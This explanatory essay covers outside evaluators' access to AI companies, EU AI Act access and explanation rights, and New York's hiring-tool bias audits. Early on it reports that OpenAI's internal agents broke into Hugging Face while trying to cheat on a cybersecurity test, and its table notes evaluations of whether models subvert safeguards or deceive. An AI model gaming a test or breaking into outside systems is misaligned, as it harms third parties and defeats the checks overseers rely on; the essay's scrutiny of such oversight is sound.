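Many questions about language models also concern the company, such as which tests it ran and what went wrong during training. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early and near-final versions of its o3 model and had reported their findings "where possible and relevant". Testers who receive only a model learn little about what the company knows.

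In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

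In September, Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In October, METR said that for experiments on unreleased models it would ideally want access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

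Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026 (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can also follow decisions about training and release, talk to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

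On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can have a few kinds of information removed, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports, citing TechCrunch. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, which does narrower biosecurity reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

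OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. The table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; publishes without approval, with limited redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
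| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception are | Six weeks; publishes nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also publishes some findings |

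thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. METR wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly, but OpenAI agreed to one training run. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not yet agreed on what it will cover.

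Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides whether to grant any extra requests they make. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, including findings on internal-only models that the public won't see.

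According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. Without that explanation, readers couldn't tell whether Apollo found no problem in an area or was unable to examine it.

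Critics think the terms still give OpenAI too much control. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow access and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company was quietly walking back Altman's promise.

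OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. The point about standards is fair, and Anthropic also says nobody has settled what evaluators should see or who should pay them. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why access falls so far short of what Altman promised.

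OpenAI's restrictions matter most for its internal-only models, because its own agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in such a model, it could tell the company and the board committee but couldn't publish the result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, as long as it has a limit.

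More access wouldn't solve everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic, because they would have to keep up with training documents, incident reports and test results while designing their own evaluations. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get teams of inspectors who follow procedures established over decades. Banks also can't dismiss their inspectors, whereas AI companies let evaluators in voluntarily.

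### What European law lets verifiers see

Regulators can demand access even when a developer hasn't offered it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to prepare technical documentation for high-risk systems before putting them on the market. High-risk systems include many used for credit scoring, hiring and welfare benefits. These duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

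National authorities will be able to see the documentation and the data used for training and testing, remotely if necessary. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. This restriction goes part of the way towards the position Google had lobbied for.

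Source code is also different from a model's trained weights, which in a credit model determine who gets a loan. The code that trains such a model may be a few hundred ordinary lines. The Act lets certain outside certifiers examine a trained model and its parameters when all other reasonable means have failed. But developers of credit and hiring models assess their own compliance, without these certifiers.

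The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and require access to them through an interface or source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR and Apollo lack these powers, but the Commission still needs people who know what to look for.

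The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender that bought its model may have only black-box access to it, in which case the lender depends on the developer for anything it can't learn from queries. Since the right covers only high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

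The EU's data protection law already provides a similar right, which the EU Court of Justice clarified in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

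The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A regulator can check such a statement with one query. But the statement doesn't show that the model treats other people fairly, and a company could choose the least embarrassing of several true statements.

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. It also held that national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

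### New York's reliance on outcome statistics

New York City's Local Law 144 asks for much less. In the yearly bias audit that it requires, the auditor calculates how often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, and of each combination of the two. Employers must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The main figure is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most often selected group}}$$

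The impact ratio can give a very different impression from the parity gap. If a tool selects 2% of women and 4% of men, the gap is only 2 percentage points, but the impact ratio is 0.5. Under a traditional US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

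An auditor can calculate these ratios without seeing the model, so the law largely avoids the conflict with trade secrecy. But few employers seem to have published any. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, used no such tool, or had decided that the law didn't apply to them.

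The city has done little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the responsible city agency enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in the law's first two years of enforcement. Rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer never told them it used one.
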